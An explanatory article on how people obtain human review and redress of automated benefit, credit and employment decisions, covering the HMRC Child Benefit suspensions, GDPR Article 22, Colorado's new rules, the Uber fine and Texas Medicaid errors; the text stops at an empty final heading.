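# Redress and human review of AI decisions: how people reach a reviewer, and what makes reviewers and maintainers find errors

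## What redress and human review are

Redress is the process through which a person harmed by a decision gets an organisation to examine it, correct it and, where money is due, pay compensation. Human review is the part of that process in which a person with the power to change a system's decision re-examines it, before or after it takes effect. Both are much older than computers, but they have become more pressing because governments and companies now use software to decide, or help decide, who receives a benefit, a loan or a job interview. For example, *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) found that AI tools arrived in US benefit offices in three waves: fraud detection, then chatbots that answer claimants' questions, then tools that help officials decide claims.

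The deployer is the organisation that uses such a system to make decisions about people. Maintainers build, configure, monitor and repair the system. They work for the deployer or for the company that sells it the software. Reviewers examine individual decisions. Reviewers and maintainers are usually different people, so a reviewer can correct a decision without the maintainers hearing about it.

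Several of the best documented failures involved fixed rules or a comparison of two databases, not machine learning. They are still relevant to AI because people face much the same difficulty in challenging a decision whichever method produced it.

### One claim, from fraud score to repair

In an invented case, Nora Pike receives a weekly housing benefit. The agency uses a model to give every claim a fraud score from 0 to 100, and the agency stops payment on any claim that scores above 80. A payroll record belonging to another woman with the same surname and date of birth has ended up in Pike's file, so Pike appears to have a job she never reported. The model gives her claim a score of 86.

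If payment stops without any official giving the claim meaningful thought, the agency has made a solely automated decision. Several laws attach special rights to such decisions. If a clerk must confirm each stop, the clerk can override the score, but people tend to accept a machine's output even when their own judgement or the evidence should have led them to a different conclusion, which researchers call automation bias. The clerk also has practical reasons to agree with the score. Checking the file takes time, and a clerk who overrides the score on a claim that later proves fraudulent will have to explain why, while few managers ask clerks to explain why they agreed with it.

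Next, the agency's staff send Pike a notice, and its contents matter. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate two things that a refused person might want. Recourse means accepting that the decision was right and learning what to change to get a better one next time. Contesting the decision means showing that it was wrong. A notice explaining that claimants with lower earnings score below 80 offers Pike recourse, which is useless to her because she has no earnings. She needs to know about the payroll record. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) makes a similar point about a refused borrower, who can understand the decision and still have no means to challenge it, because the organisation chooses what to explain. The agency has little to gain from a fuller notice, which would mostly give people evidence against it.

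Pike then asks the agency to look again. Such a request is an appeal, whether it goes to the same organisation or to an outside body such as a tribunal. She may recover her income, but only after spending hours on the phone and hunting for documents. If the agency counts only finished calls, the call handler gains nothing by passing her to someone with access to the file. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, divide the claimant's side of the process into four steps: starting it, choosing where to complain, collecting evidence, and receiving and responding to the decision. Pi and Proctor point out that many people fail at the first step because they do not know that an AI system played any part.

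If the appeal gets through, a reviewer investigates. She opens the file, notices an employer that Pike has never mentioned, and calls the employer's payroll office. This takes an afternoon. If the agency pays or rates her by the number of cases she closes, that afternoon counts against her, and a reviewer who upheld the score in five minutes would look more productive. To find out which reviewers really investigate, a manager can put a planted error in the queue, which is a case whose output the manager already knows is wrong (some papers call it a sentinel task).

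The reviewer then corrects the error by reversing the decision, and payments restart. The agency loses a saving it may already have recorded. If the agency pays a contractor a share of whatever the contractor's decisions save or recover, known as a contingency payment, the reversal also reduces the contractor's income.

The remedy is a separate matter, because restarting payment does not make up for the weeks Pike went without. The agency might pay the arrears, cover her overdraft charges and apologise. Pi and Proctor list restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction (such as an apology) and guarantees of non-repetition as remedies. The finance department pays for the first two, and a generous remedy may lead to more claims.

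Pike now has everything she asked for, and many processes stop here. But the agency's software matches payroll records to benefit files by surname and date of birth, and Pike is unlikely to be the only person who shares both with a stranger. A look-back is a search through past decisions for other people affected by the same error. The agency's managers have to order it, and each person they find means another repayment and perhaps more bad press. Finally, the maintainers have to repair the matching rule, for instance by requiring a national insurance number. This takes time from their other work and means admitting a mistake, often their own. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls for remedies that fix both the outcome and the rule that produced it.

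Pike clearly benefits when the error is found. Almost everyone else in the story loses something, unless the agency has deliberately arranged things to prevent that.

### Checking before the money stops, or after

A person whose payment has stopped has to live without it while somebody checks. This happened in 2025, when HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, tried to find people who still drew Child Benefit after moving abroad. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026) describes the case in detail. The Home Office compared benefit records with airline passenger data and gave HMRC the names of people who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. The data matching used no AI, and staff decided to suspend the payments.

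In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked for payroll evidence that the claimant was still working in Britain. That check removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. The experienced staff were not available for the full rollout in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary workers. It judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. By October, HMRC had suspended 23,794 claims.

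After callers, MPs and journalists raised the alarm, HMRC ran a simplified payroll check on the claims it had already suspended. By mid-November it had automatically reinstated 5,327 of them, more than a fifth of the suspended claims. Many of those families would not have missed a payment if HMRC had kept the check early in the process. By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed that around 14,000 of the suspended claims, or 59%, were eligible. When it restarted the scheme in March 2026, it restored the early check and gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension.

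Review before a decision takes effect requires someone to look at cases that are mostly in order, and ineligible people keep receiving money in the meantime. HMRC had a reason for suspending payments at once, because 61% of the enquiries it opened in the pilot ended in a finding of ineligibility. But the pilot included the early check, and HMRC then removed that check without formally assessing what would follow.

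### One wrong case and a fault that repeats

A decision can go wrong in several ways, and the differences affect what a reviewer has to look for. Freiesleben and colleagues use notation to distinguish them. Let *x* be the true facts about a claimant that the system takes into account, and *p(x)* the true probability that a claim with those facts is fraudulent. The deployer picks a threshold τ, here 0.8, and the facts warrant stopping payment when *p(x)* > τ. The deployer doesn't know *x* or *p(x)*. It has recorded facts *x̃*, which may be false, and a model's estimate *p̂*, so it stops payment when *p̂(x̃)* > τ.

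Pike's data were wrong (*x̃* differs from *x*), and the same model would clear her if someone corrected the record. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a starker case from the HMRC scheme, in which records showed a mother taking a flight when she had never checked in for it and was in hospital with sepsis.

Wrong inference means that the model reaches the wrong conclusion from an accurate record. This is harder to prove, but disagreement between versions of a model is a useful warning sign. A model retrained from a different random starting point may perform just as well overall but give different results for particular people. If 100 equally good versions are run on one claimant's accurate record, and 70 would stop her payment while 30 would not, at least 30 are wrong whatever the right answer is. Unless the deployer has some reason to prefer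 the version it happened to pick, the chance that its model is wrong about her is therefore at least 30%. Freiesleben and colleagues treat such disagreement as grounds for reversing a decision, but at 30% it looks more like a strong reason for a person to investigate.

Even a perfect model would misjudge some people. Of every 100 claimants whose true probability of fraud is 0.85, which is above the threshold, 15 are honest. Nothing in the data the system uses distinguishes them from the other 85. They need a reviewer who will accept evidence the model never had, such as a landlord's letter, and has the authority to act on it.

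A decision can also be wrong because the rule behind it is unlawful or foolish, even when the data are right and the estimate is sound. For example, a threshold might be far too low, or a rule might end a claim after any long absence abroad even where the law makes exceptions. A reviewer who checks only whether staff applied the rule correctly will uphold all of these decisions.

Any of these errors can be a one-off. If a clerk mistypes a date of birth, one person is harmed, and correcting that file fixes the error. An error repeats when its cause lies in something that every case passes through. HMRC's travel data covered only flights, so anyone who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and over the land border appeared never to have returned. About 800 residents of Northern Ireland were among the suspended claimants.

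Faults that repeat are more harmful than isolated ones and harder to see from inside a single case. Pi and Proctor cite iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. Each rejection looked isolated, and the pattern appeared only when someone compared them, which an individual appeal gives nobody a reason to do. Legal scholars have worried about this since the 1970s, when Jerry Mashaw argued that fair hearings could not by themselves make a mass system accurate, and that agencies also had to manage for accuracy. *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement* (1973), published by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, called for standards for measuring the accuracy, timeliness and fairness of decisions, and for continuous evaluation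 against them.

### Why complaints reveal only one kind of error

A system that decides claims can refuse someone who qualifies or approve someone who does not. Only people who were wrongly refused have a reason to complain, and many who were wrongly approved do not know about the error.

Some invented figures show the size of this distortion. Pike's agency decides 10,000 claims. It stops 1,000, of which 200 were honest, and continues to pay 9,000, of which 300 should have stopped. It has made 500 errors, a rate of 5%. Of the 1,000 people whose claims were stopped, 100 appeal and 60 win. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change, is therefore 60%, although the error rate is 5% and only 20% of the stopped claims were honest. The overturn rate depends heavily on who appeals. If the agency made appealing so tiresome that only the 20 people with the strongest cases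 persisted, and 18 won, the rate would rise to 90% without any change in the quality of the decisions. Neither overturn rate includes the 300 wrongful approvals.

Most wrongful refusals can also go without a complaint. Calls to HMRC from people caught up in the travel-data scheme rose from 132 a week in mid-September 2025 to 3,205 at the end of October, yet formal complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not increase. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. Some 14,000 eligible families had their payments suspended, so these low totals are better evidence of how few people claim what they might be due than of how claimants fared, which is how HMRC interpreted them.

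An organisation has to go looking for wrongful approvals, and it often has good financial reasons to do so. US law requires the Social Security Administration to check at least half of the disability approvals that state offices make, before they take effect. In the 2024 fiscal year, its staff examined 354,496 approvals and changed about 5,700 of them, or 1.6%, to refusals, according to the agency's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*. The agency estimates that the programme saves about $12 for every dollar it costs. It also expects only about 3,200 of the reversals to survive appeal, so the search for wrongful approvals seems to create a fair number of wrongful refusals.

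HMRC let suspended claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which got money back to families quickly. The National Audit Office thought this had probably also lowered the standard of evidence. If so, the 59% probably includes some people who did not qualify.

Checking a sample of both approvals and refusals, whether or not anyone has objected, avoids the bias in complaints. The US food-aid programme does this. The US Department of Agriculture, or USDA (2026), put the payment error rate for 2025 at 10.62%, counting both underpayments and overpayments. A separate measure covers faulty refusals, and Ho and colleagues report that officials handled nearly half of all refusals in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* tables put the 2024 rate at 18.40% in Idaho and 82.30% in Georgia.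 Because the measure includes defective letters, Georgia's rate does not mean that four in five of the people it refused were entitled to food aid, but it does suggest that many of them would have struggled to work out whether they were.

### Access and motive

In practice, redress depends on two things. The first is whether the person can reach someone able to investigate, which a formal right of appeal does not guarantee. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) describes US civil courts, where tenants and debtors usually have notice, a hearing and a right of appeal, but millions of them lack the capacity to use any of these. HMRC's claimants could also appeal, but for travel to most European countries, HMRC first sent them a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, which it had never tested on anyone.

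The other problem is that the person they reach may have no reason to look for errors. Pi and Proctor observe that companies without regulatory pressure, financial penalties or a reputation at stake may neglect their complaint channels. Individual staff may lack an incentive too. Where errors are rare, a reviewer who always agrees with the system will nearly always be right. During its first rollout, HMRC tracked compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses it had prevented, but had no direct target for how claimants were treated. Restoring a family's wrongly suspended payments did not count towards the losses prevented.

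## What the law requires of a human review

The European Union, Britain, Colorado and California all have laws that let some people ask for a human review of an automated decision, though the Colorado and California rules don't start until 1 January 2027. The laws differ most in what triggers the right. In the EU and Britain, the main right applies when nobody took a meaningful part in the decision. In Colorado, it will apply when software affected the outcome, even if a person made the final choice. Under the European rule, Nora Pike, the invented claimant who lost her housing benefit over a fraud score, may have a special right to a review if the clerk merely pressed "confirm", but not if the clerk gave her file real thought.

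### The EU's privacy law and its AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A deployer may automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides its own safeguards. A deployer that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It has a month to answer a request, and can take two more months if the case is complex. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

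Article 22 applies to fixed rules as well as to machine learning. It covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but European regulators don't accept that a company can escape it just by having somebody click a button. According to a National Law Review article, routine approval of a system's recommendation is unlikely to be enough, and the reviewer needs the information, authority and ability to depart from it.

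In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the article. A lender had turned down a woman's loan application after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to make either company explain the score, because the lender could not explain it and SCHUFA, which could, had supposedly made no decision. The ruling would also help Pike if her clerk confirmed nearly every stop, although "strongly" leaves national courts much room for disagreement.

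The Dutch Data Protection Authority has one of the strictest positions on explaining automated decisions. Its consultation draft of April 2026 suggests that making such decisions lawfully with an opaque large language model may be practically impossible, according to a Mondaq comparison of European and American rules. The comparison itself argues for a less strict view, in which a company can still explain which data, policies and controls it used.

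The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding public benefits. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that whoever oversees it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these duties for these systems until 2 December 2027. The Act covers only AI, so systems that only follow rules written by people generally fall outside it.

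Article 86 gives the affected person an explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision, and Article 85 lets people complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. Neither article entitles the person to a review. If Pike learned from the explanation that the model had used another woman's payroll record, she would still need the GDPR or an ordinary appeal to get her money back.

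### The Uber fine

The largest fine so far for breaking Article 22 concerns Uber drivers, who cannot earn through the app if Uber deactivates their accounts. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the case went to the Dutch authority, which began investigating in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*.

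The complaint covered more than automated decisions. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, then €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU. It fined the company another €824,990,000 for the automated decisions on 17 August 2026.

The Dutch data protection authority found that, in incidents between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts with no human involvement. The software temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud, such as taking a needless detour to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. It also did so for low customer ratings, and made the deactivation permanent if the ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations,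 according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

Uber disputes much of this and has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. By its count, it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

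Divided among those 126 drivers, the fine comes to about €6.5 million each. But that count covers a single year and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, and the authority set the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover. The dispute over permanent deactivations seems more important, because it is about whether a person looked at those cases at all. If someone did, the next question will be how much they did. Uber's point about brief suspensions is a weaker defence, because a driver loses income from the first day and a later review doesn't change how the suspension began.

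The fine does not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain data about the decisions, is preparing a class action to seek compensation. Six years passed between the complaint and the decision, so a driver who lost a month's income in 2019 has gained very little from it so far. But the risk of a large fine now gives other companies a reason to put a person into the process.

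### Britain loosens the rule

Britain kept the GDPR after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply to decisions from 5 February 2026 onwards. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A deployer can now automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits where it uses sensitive data such as health records. But it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The time limit is still a month with a possible extension, and the maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

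The safeguards apply to a significant decision that had "no meaningful human involvement". Parliament used the same words in the parallel rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies, as *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) records. On 31 March, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explained how it interprets them in draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Under the draft, the human decision-maker must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge or override it, according to Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026). The guidance was still a draft in mid-November 2026, when ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed the regulator's products on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice has also yet to appear.

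These rights probably apply to few decisions. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that 1% of British businesses with digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, used solely automated decisions in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations automate heavily but keep a person somewhere in the process and call the system "decision support". Financial services firms described only 2% of their uses of automated decision-making as fully autonomous.

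HMRC's travel-data scheme shows what this leaves out, because staff decided to suspend the payments. Even if they had done so after February 2026, a claimant who wanted to rely on the new articles would first have had to show that the staff's involvement was not meaningful. An ordinary appeal does not depend on how the decision was made.

In a government survey, 84% of organisations that use AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026) notes that when the ICO itself looked at more than 30 employers, it found that they often relied on recruitment tools without effective human oversight.

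### Colorado and California

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, but the legislators avoided the word "solely". Having a person review every output does not exempt a company, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses. For example, the Act may well apply if a hiring manager mostly interviews the applicants whom a tool ranked highest, even though the manager chooses whom to hire.

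But the Act has wide exclusions. It leaves out technology for fraud prevention, most organisations under the federal health privacy law, and insurers that already follow a separate Colorado law on algorithms. It covers work only where there is, or may be, an employer and an employee, which would probably exclude Uber drivers who work as independent contractors. The state's Department of Law has also said that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The Act would not cover Pike's case, both because the score was for fraud and because it came from a public agency.

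For people it does cover, the Act defines a review unusually precisely. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. They must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not default to the system's output. They must also have enough information to understand the system's purpose, limits, types of input and main factors. In a case like Pike's, the reviewer would have to open the payroll record and check whose it was, because the score is not primary evidence.

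The Department of Law spent the autumn turning this into rules. Its August draft, which Duane Morris (2026) describes, called for a reviewer who, wherever feasible, had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. It barred the reviewer from using another automated decision tool. It also required the company to suspend the adverse outcome during the review where possible, and to give reasons specific to the person's evidence. The October draft gave companies 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to finish the review. The Act itself requires notice of an adverse outcome within 30 days.

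A company owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the department's final rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, make this depend on factors such as the harm to the person, the cost of review, technical feasibility and the supply of qualified staff. They also require a company that refuses a review to support its refusal with specific evidence. Putting this burden on the company makes sense, since only the company knows what a review costs. The October draft also presumed that review was reasonable where someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as food or shelter. Most rejected job applicants could not use that presumption, though, and would depend on how the employer weighed the factors.

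Enforcement looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and until 2030 a company usually has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. The AI company xAI has also challenged the Act in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the Act, and that the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

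California's rules begin on the same day, but their threshold is closer to Europe's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different". California regulates tools that replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making, and generally lets people opt out of them. A business need not offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a person who reviews the output, knows how to use it and has authority to change the decision. The opt-out also has exceptions for some hiring and for the allocation of work.

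The four main laws compare as follows.

| Law | Decisions it covers | Trigger | What the reviewer must be able to do | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | No meaningful human part in the decision | Reconsider the case, with the authority and information to change the result | One month, plus two if complex | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
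| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) | High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits | Use of a high-risk AI system | Understand, disregard or reverse the output, though the affected person has no right to demand this | None for the explanation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the oversight duties |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | No meaningful human involvement | Understand and override the output, with real authority (draft guidance) | One month, plus two if complex | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
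| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Seven fields, with wide exclusions | Software materially influenced an adverse outcome | Weigh primary evidence, not default to the output, and override it | 45 days (October draft) | $20,000 per violation |

### The case for lighter duties

Automation has benefits for the people it makes decisions about. The ICO's impact assessment lists faster decisions, more consistent application of rules and better fraud detection. A family waiting for its first payment would have to wait longer if an official had to review every approval. The assessment also cites a government estimate that algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31.

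Whether cost is a serious objection to human review depends on how many cases the law requires people to review. Suppose a review costs Pike's agency £60. Reviewing all 10,000 claims in the earlier example would cost £600,000. Reviewing only the 1,000 stops would cost £60,000, or £300 for each of the 200 wrongful ones if the reviewers caught them all. Reviewing only the 100 appeals would cost £6,000 and correct 60 decisions, at £100 each, but would leave 140 honest people without their money. Cost is therefore a serious objection to reviewing every claim, but a fairly weak one to reviewing decisions on request, which is what these laws mostly require.

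Objections to cost have already changed the law in Colorado. The 2026 Act replaced a 2024 law that had not yet taken effect, after years of negotiation in which technology companies warned of its burdens, as Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) recounts. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, wants the new requirements lightened too. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains that the state has published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost businesses, and asks for at least 12 months to comply. The complaint about the missing estimate is fair, because without one nobody can tell whether a small employer could afford a given duty. The consumer group EPIC and two allies asked the state for stronger rules.

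Crenshaw's most interesting objection is that the October draft removes a company's reason to conduct human review. The draft presumes that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the tool's output and reached a result consistent with it. A careful reviewer who studies the evidence and agrees with the tool would therefore trigger the presumption just as a careless one would. The objection has some merit, although the company can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial primary evidence.

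Europe's trigger has the opposite fault, because a company can escape Article 22 by adding a person to the process, so it has a reason to add the cheapest person a regulator will accept. Colorado's version looks better for those affected, because they can ask for a review without first proving how much thought a person gave the decision. It also leaves companies some reason to decide carefully the first time, since someone who gets the job or the loan has no adverse outcome to challenge.

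The Chamber also asked Colorado to confirm that simple "if-then" cut-offs fall outside the Act because they exercise no discretion. Confirming this would be a mistake, because a rule that stops payment to everyone with a matching surname and date of birth exercises no discretion either, and it can harm thousands of people in the same way.

Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that another question at the October hearing on the draft rules was whether to judge a review by its quality and independence or by whether the reviewer changed the outcome. Outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of review when there are few cases. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches every error, the chance that she overrides nothing in 50 cases is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Over 500 cases, it falls to about 1 in 24,000. A regulator should therefore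 be suspicious of a long unbroken run of agreement, unless the system's error rate is far below 2%.

### Authority without a reason to use it

These laws all address what the reviewer is able to do, but none regulates how the deployer pays reviewers, how many cases it expects them to close, or whether anyone checks that they find errors.

Colorado's October draft came closest. It protected reviewers from steering and retaliation. If a company used an outside reviewer, the contract had to prevent the company from influencing individual decisions, and the company could supervise only administration and performance. But "performance" might easily include speed. A company could pay £5 per completed review, expect 12 an hour, never comment on a particular case, and reasonably argue that it had complied. A reviewer in Pike's case would have full authority to spend a four-hour afternoon calling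 the payroll office, but would lose about £240 in fees by doing so.

The Colorado Act forbids reviewers to default to the system's output, but it does not restrict the speed targets that encourage them to do so. The ban is also hard to enforce, because a reviewer who agrees with the system after five minutes may have had an easy case. The August draft would have helped investigators by requiring companies to keep timestamps, a list of the evidence available to the reviewer, and a written justification for each result, though the attorney general's office would still have had to request and read those records.

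Large fines may persuade a company to attend to the quality of its reviews without any rule about pay, but so far there is little evidence of this. The Dutch authority fined Uber because no person was involved, and a company can fix that by hiring people, whether or not they find mistakes. A company that wants to keep its costs down has little reason to check whether they do.

Legislators may also have had good reasons for not regulating reviewers' pay. Reviewers range from call-centre staff to doctors, and a single rule on targets would suit few of them. Such a rule would also meet resistance. Crenshaw already calls the October draft too prescriptive, arguing that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. But the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not default to the machine.

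## How people reach a person who can help

A reviewer can correct an error only if the case reaches her. First, the affected person has to learn of the decision, get a reason they can answer, find somebody with the power to act, meet the deadlines, gather evidence, and manage without the money or treatment in the meantime. Small losses at each stage add up. If a fifth of people gave up at each of these six stages, only about 26% would reach a reviewer (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

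### How Texas cut off eligible people

One of the largest recent failures of access involved Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. To decide who is eligible, Texas uses the Texas Integrated Eligibility Redesign System (TIERS), which the consulting firm Deloitte developed and maintains. TIERS is simple rule-based software that uses decision tables to apply written rules to claimants' records.

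During the COVID-19 pandemic, the federal government paid states extra to keep everyone enrolled in Medicaid. States could remove people again from April 2023, and ProPublica reported that Texas did so faster than any other state. Nearly 1.4 million Texans lost coverage without the state finding them ineligible, for reasons such as failing to return a form.

GAO (2024), the audit office of the US Congress, reports that about 100,000 eligible Texans lost their cover because of errors in the state's TIERS system. TIERS removed some people without processing the renewal forms they had returned, and removed some women after miscalculating how long their cover should last after childbirth. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the programme, found these errors only after outside groups warned it. CMS says that Texas has since restored these people's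 cover.

Restoring lost Medicaid cover could take months. The advocacy groups NHeLP, EPIC and Upturn complained about TIERS to the US consumer protection regulator (*Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint*, 2024). They quote Texas staff who wrote that about 68,000 people wrongly lost cover in May 2023 and did not get it back until 5 August. A Texas spokesperson told Axios that the state reinstates people if necessary (*Software errors forced many to lose Medicaid, complaint to FTC alleges*, 2024). Deloitte told KFF Health News that the states own these systems and specify how they work (*A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*).

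### Notice and reasons

Many people learn of a decision only when they feel its effects. Lone Star Legal Aid (2026) describes a Texas mother who had submitted all the renewal paperwork for her disabled son. When she took him to the doctor, she found out that he had lost Medicaid.

A deployer can lower this barrier by notifying people of a decision through more than one channel before it takes effect, and by telling them that software made or recommended it. Of the six states whose officials GAO interviewed, three had started using methods such as texts, emails and automated messages to reach people whose coverage was up for renewal. GAO does not report how many more people replied as a result.

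The notice also has to give a reason the person can answer, as Nora Pike could if hers named the employer in the payroll record. Marie Noon, a Michigan woman with a rare form of arthritis, received a fairly specific reason. KFF Health News reports that the state denied her Medicaid in September 2025 with a notice that gave incorrect information about her income and said she was not disabled. Her lawyer believes the state's computer system failed to register her disability and so used the wrong income formula. Michigan says it knows of no widespread problem of this kind, and Deloitte, which runs the system, says it found no anomalies that routinely cause such denials.

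Noon knew which facts were wrong, but she still needed about four months and a lawyer to get her cover. Specific reasons are easy to provide, and a person can hardly contest a decision without them, but her case suggests that they help little if nobody acts on the reply. A deployer could measure their effect by sending randomly chosen groups two versions of a notice, one with specific reasons and one without, and comparing how many wrongful decisions each group gets reversed.

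People also need to know that they can appeal, and by when. A class action in Florida alleged that the state had not adequately told people why it was ending their Medicaid, or that they could appeal before losing it. Florida denied this, and the case was still awaiting judgement in November 2024, when KFF Health News covered it in *Florida’s Deloitte-Run Computer System Cut Off New Moms Entitled to Medicaid*.

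### Finding someone with the power to act

Just before Christmas 2022, Robert Austin and his young daughter were living in his car in El Paso, Texas. He applied for food aid, emergency cash and Medicaid for her. They qualified, but the state turned them down. Each time he called to ask why, he ended up in the same loop and never reached a person who could explain the decision. This account comes from *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian that blames a Deloitte system.

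Noon reached people by phone, but she says they "didn't know anything about" the Medicaid programme she had applied to. The person who answers therefore needs to see the file, understand the rules, and be able either to change the decision or to pass the case to someone who can. One way to arrange this is to name a contact on the notice, so that the claimant doesn't have to start again with someone new on every call.

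The best support for this design comes from a little-known channel. Lawyers at the Florida Health Justice Project often get Medicaid coverage restored for eligible people by writing directly to the state agency's general counsel, according to a KFF Health News story republished by Today in the Markets. Three women regained their coverage after asking the project for help. The lawyers probably choose strong cases and describe the error clearly, so people who wrote to the same address themselves might do less well. Still, the agency could evidently fix these cases quickly once they reached someone with authority.

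That office could not handle every claimant in Florida, and a named contact with thousands of files is not much better than a phone loop. Texas now has too many applications for its staff. Its Medicaid backlog grew from about 1,600 applications in January 2026 to more than 210,000 in August, according to KERA's *Texas’ Medicaid application backlog grows to more than 210,000, state data shows* (2026). Another 150,000 food-aid applications were waiting, so the state had about 60 pending applications for each of its 6,000 eligibility workers. The median Medicaid application took about 70 days.

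The causes include new federal rules and an old system that needs a lot of manual data entry. The state says the new food-aid rules require a thorough review of every case. KERA's *Texas health agency asks lawmakers for additional funding* (2026) explains that the state has too few people to do this quickly, and that 642 temporary posts will expire by August 2027 unless legislators fund them. In October, Huff and Draeger-Mazer's *Texas SNAP participation drops to a 17-year low amid fed changes* (2026) reported that the state was handling 64% of food-aid applications on time, against a required 95%.

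*More than 200,000 Texans are waiting for Medicaid approval* (Huff and Keemahill, 2026) describes a woman who applied for pregnancy cover in December 2025 and heard nothing until she was more than four months pregnant. She was waiting for a first decision, not an appeal, but appeals can also stall when there are too few staff. An organisation that promises everyone access to a person has to hire enough people to provide it.

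### Deadlines and evidence

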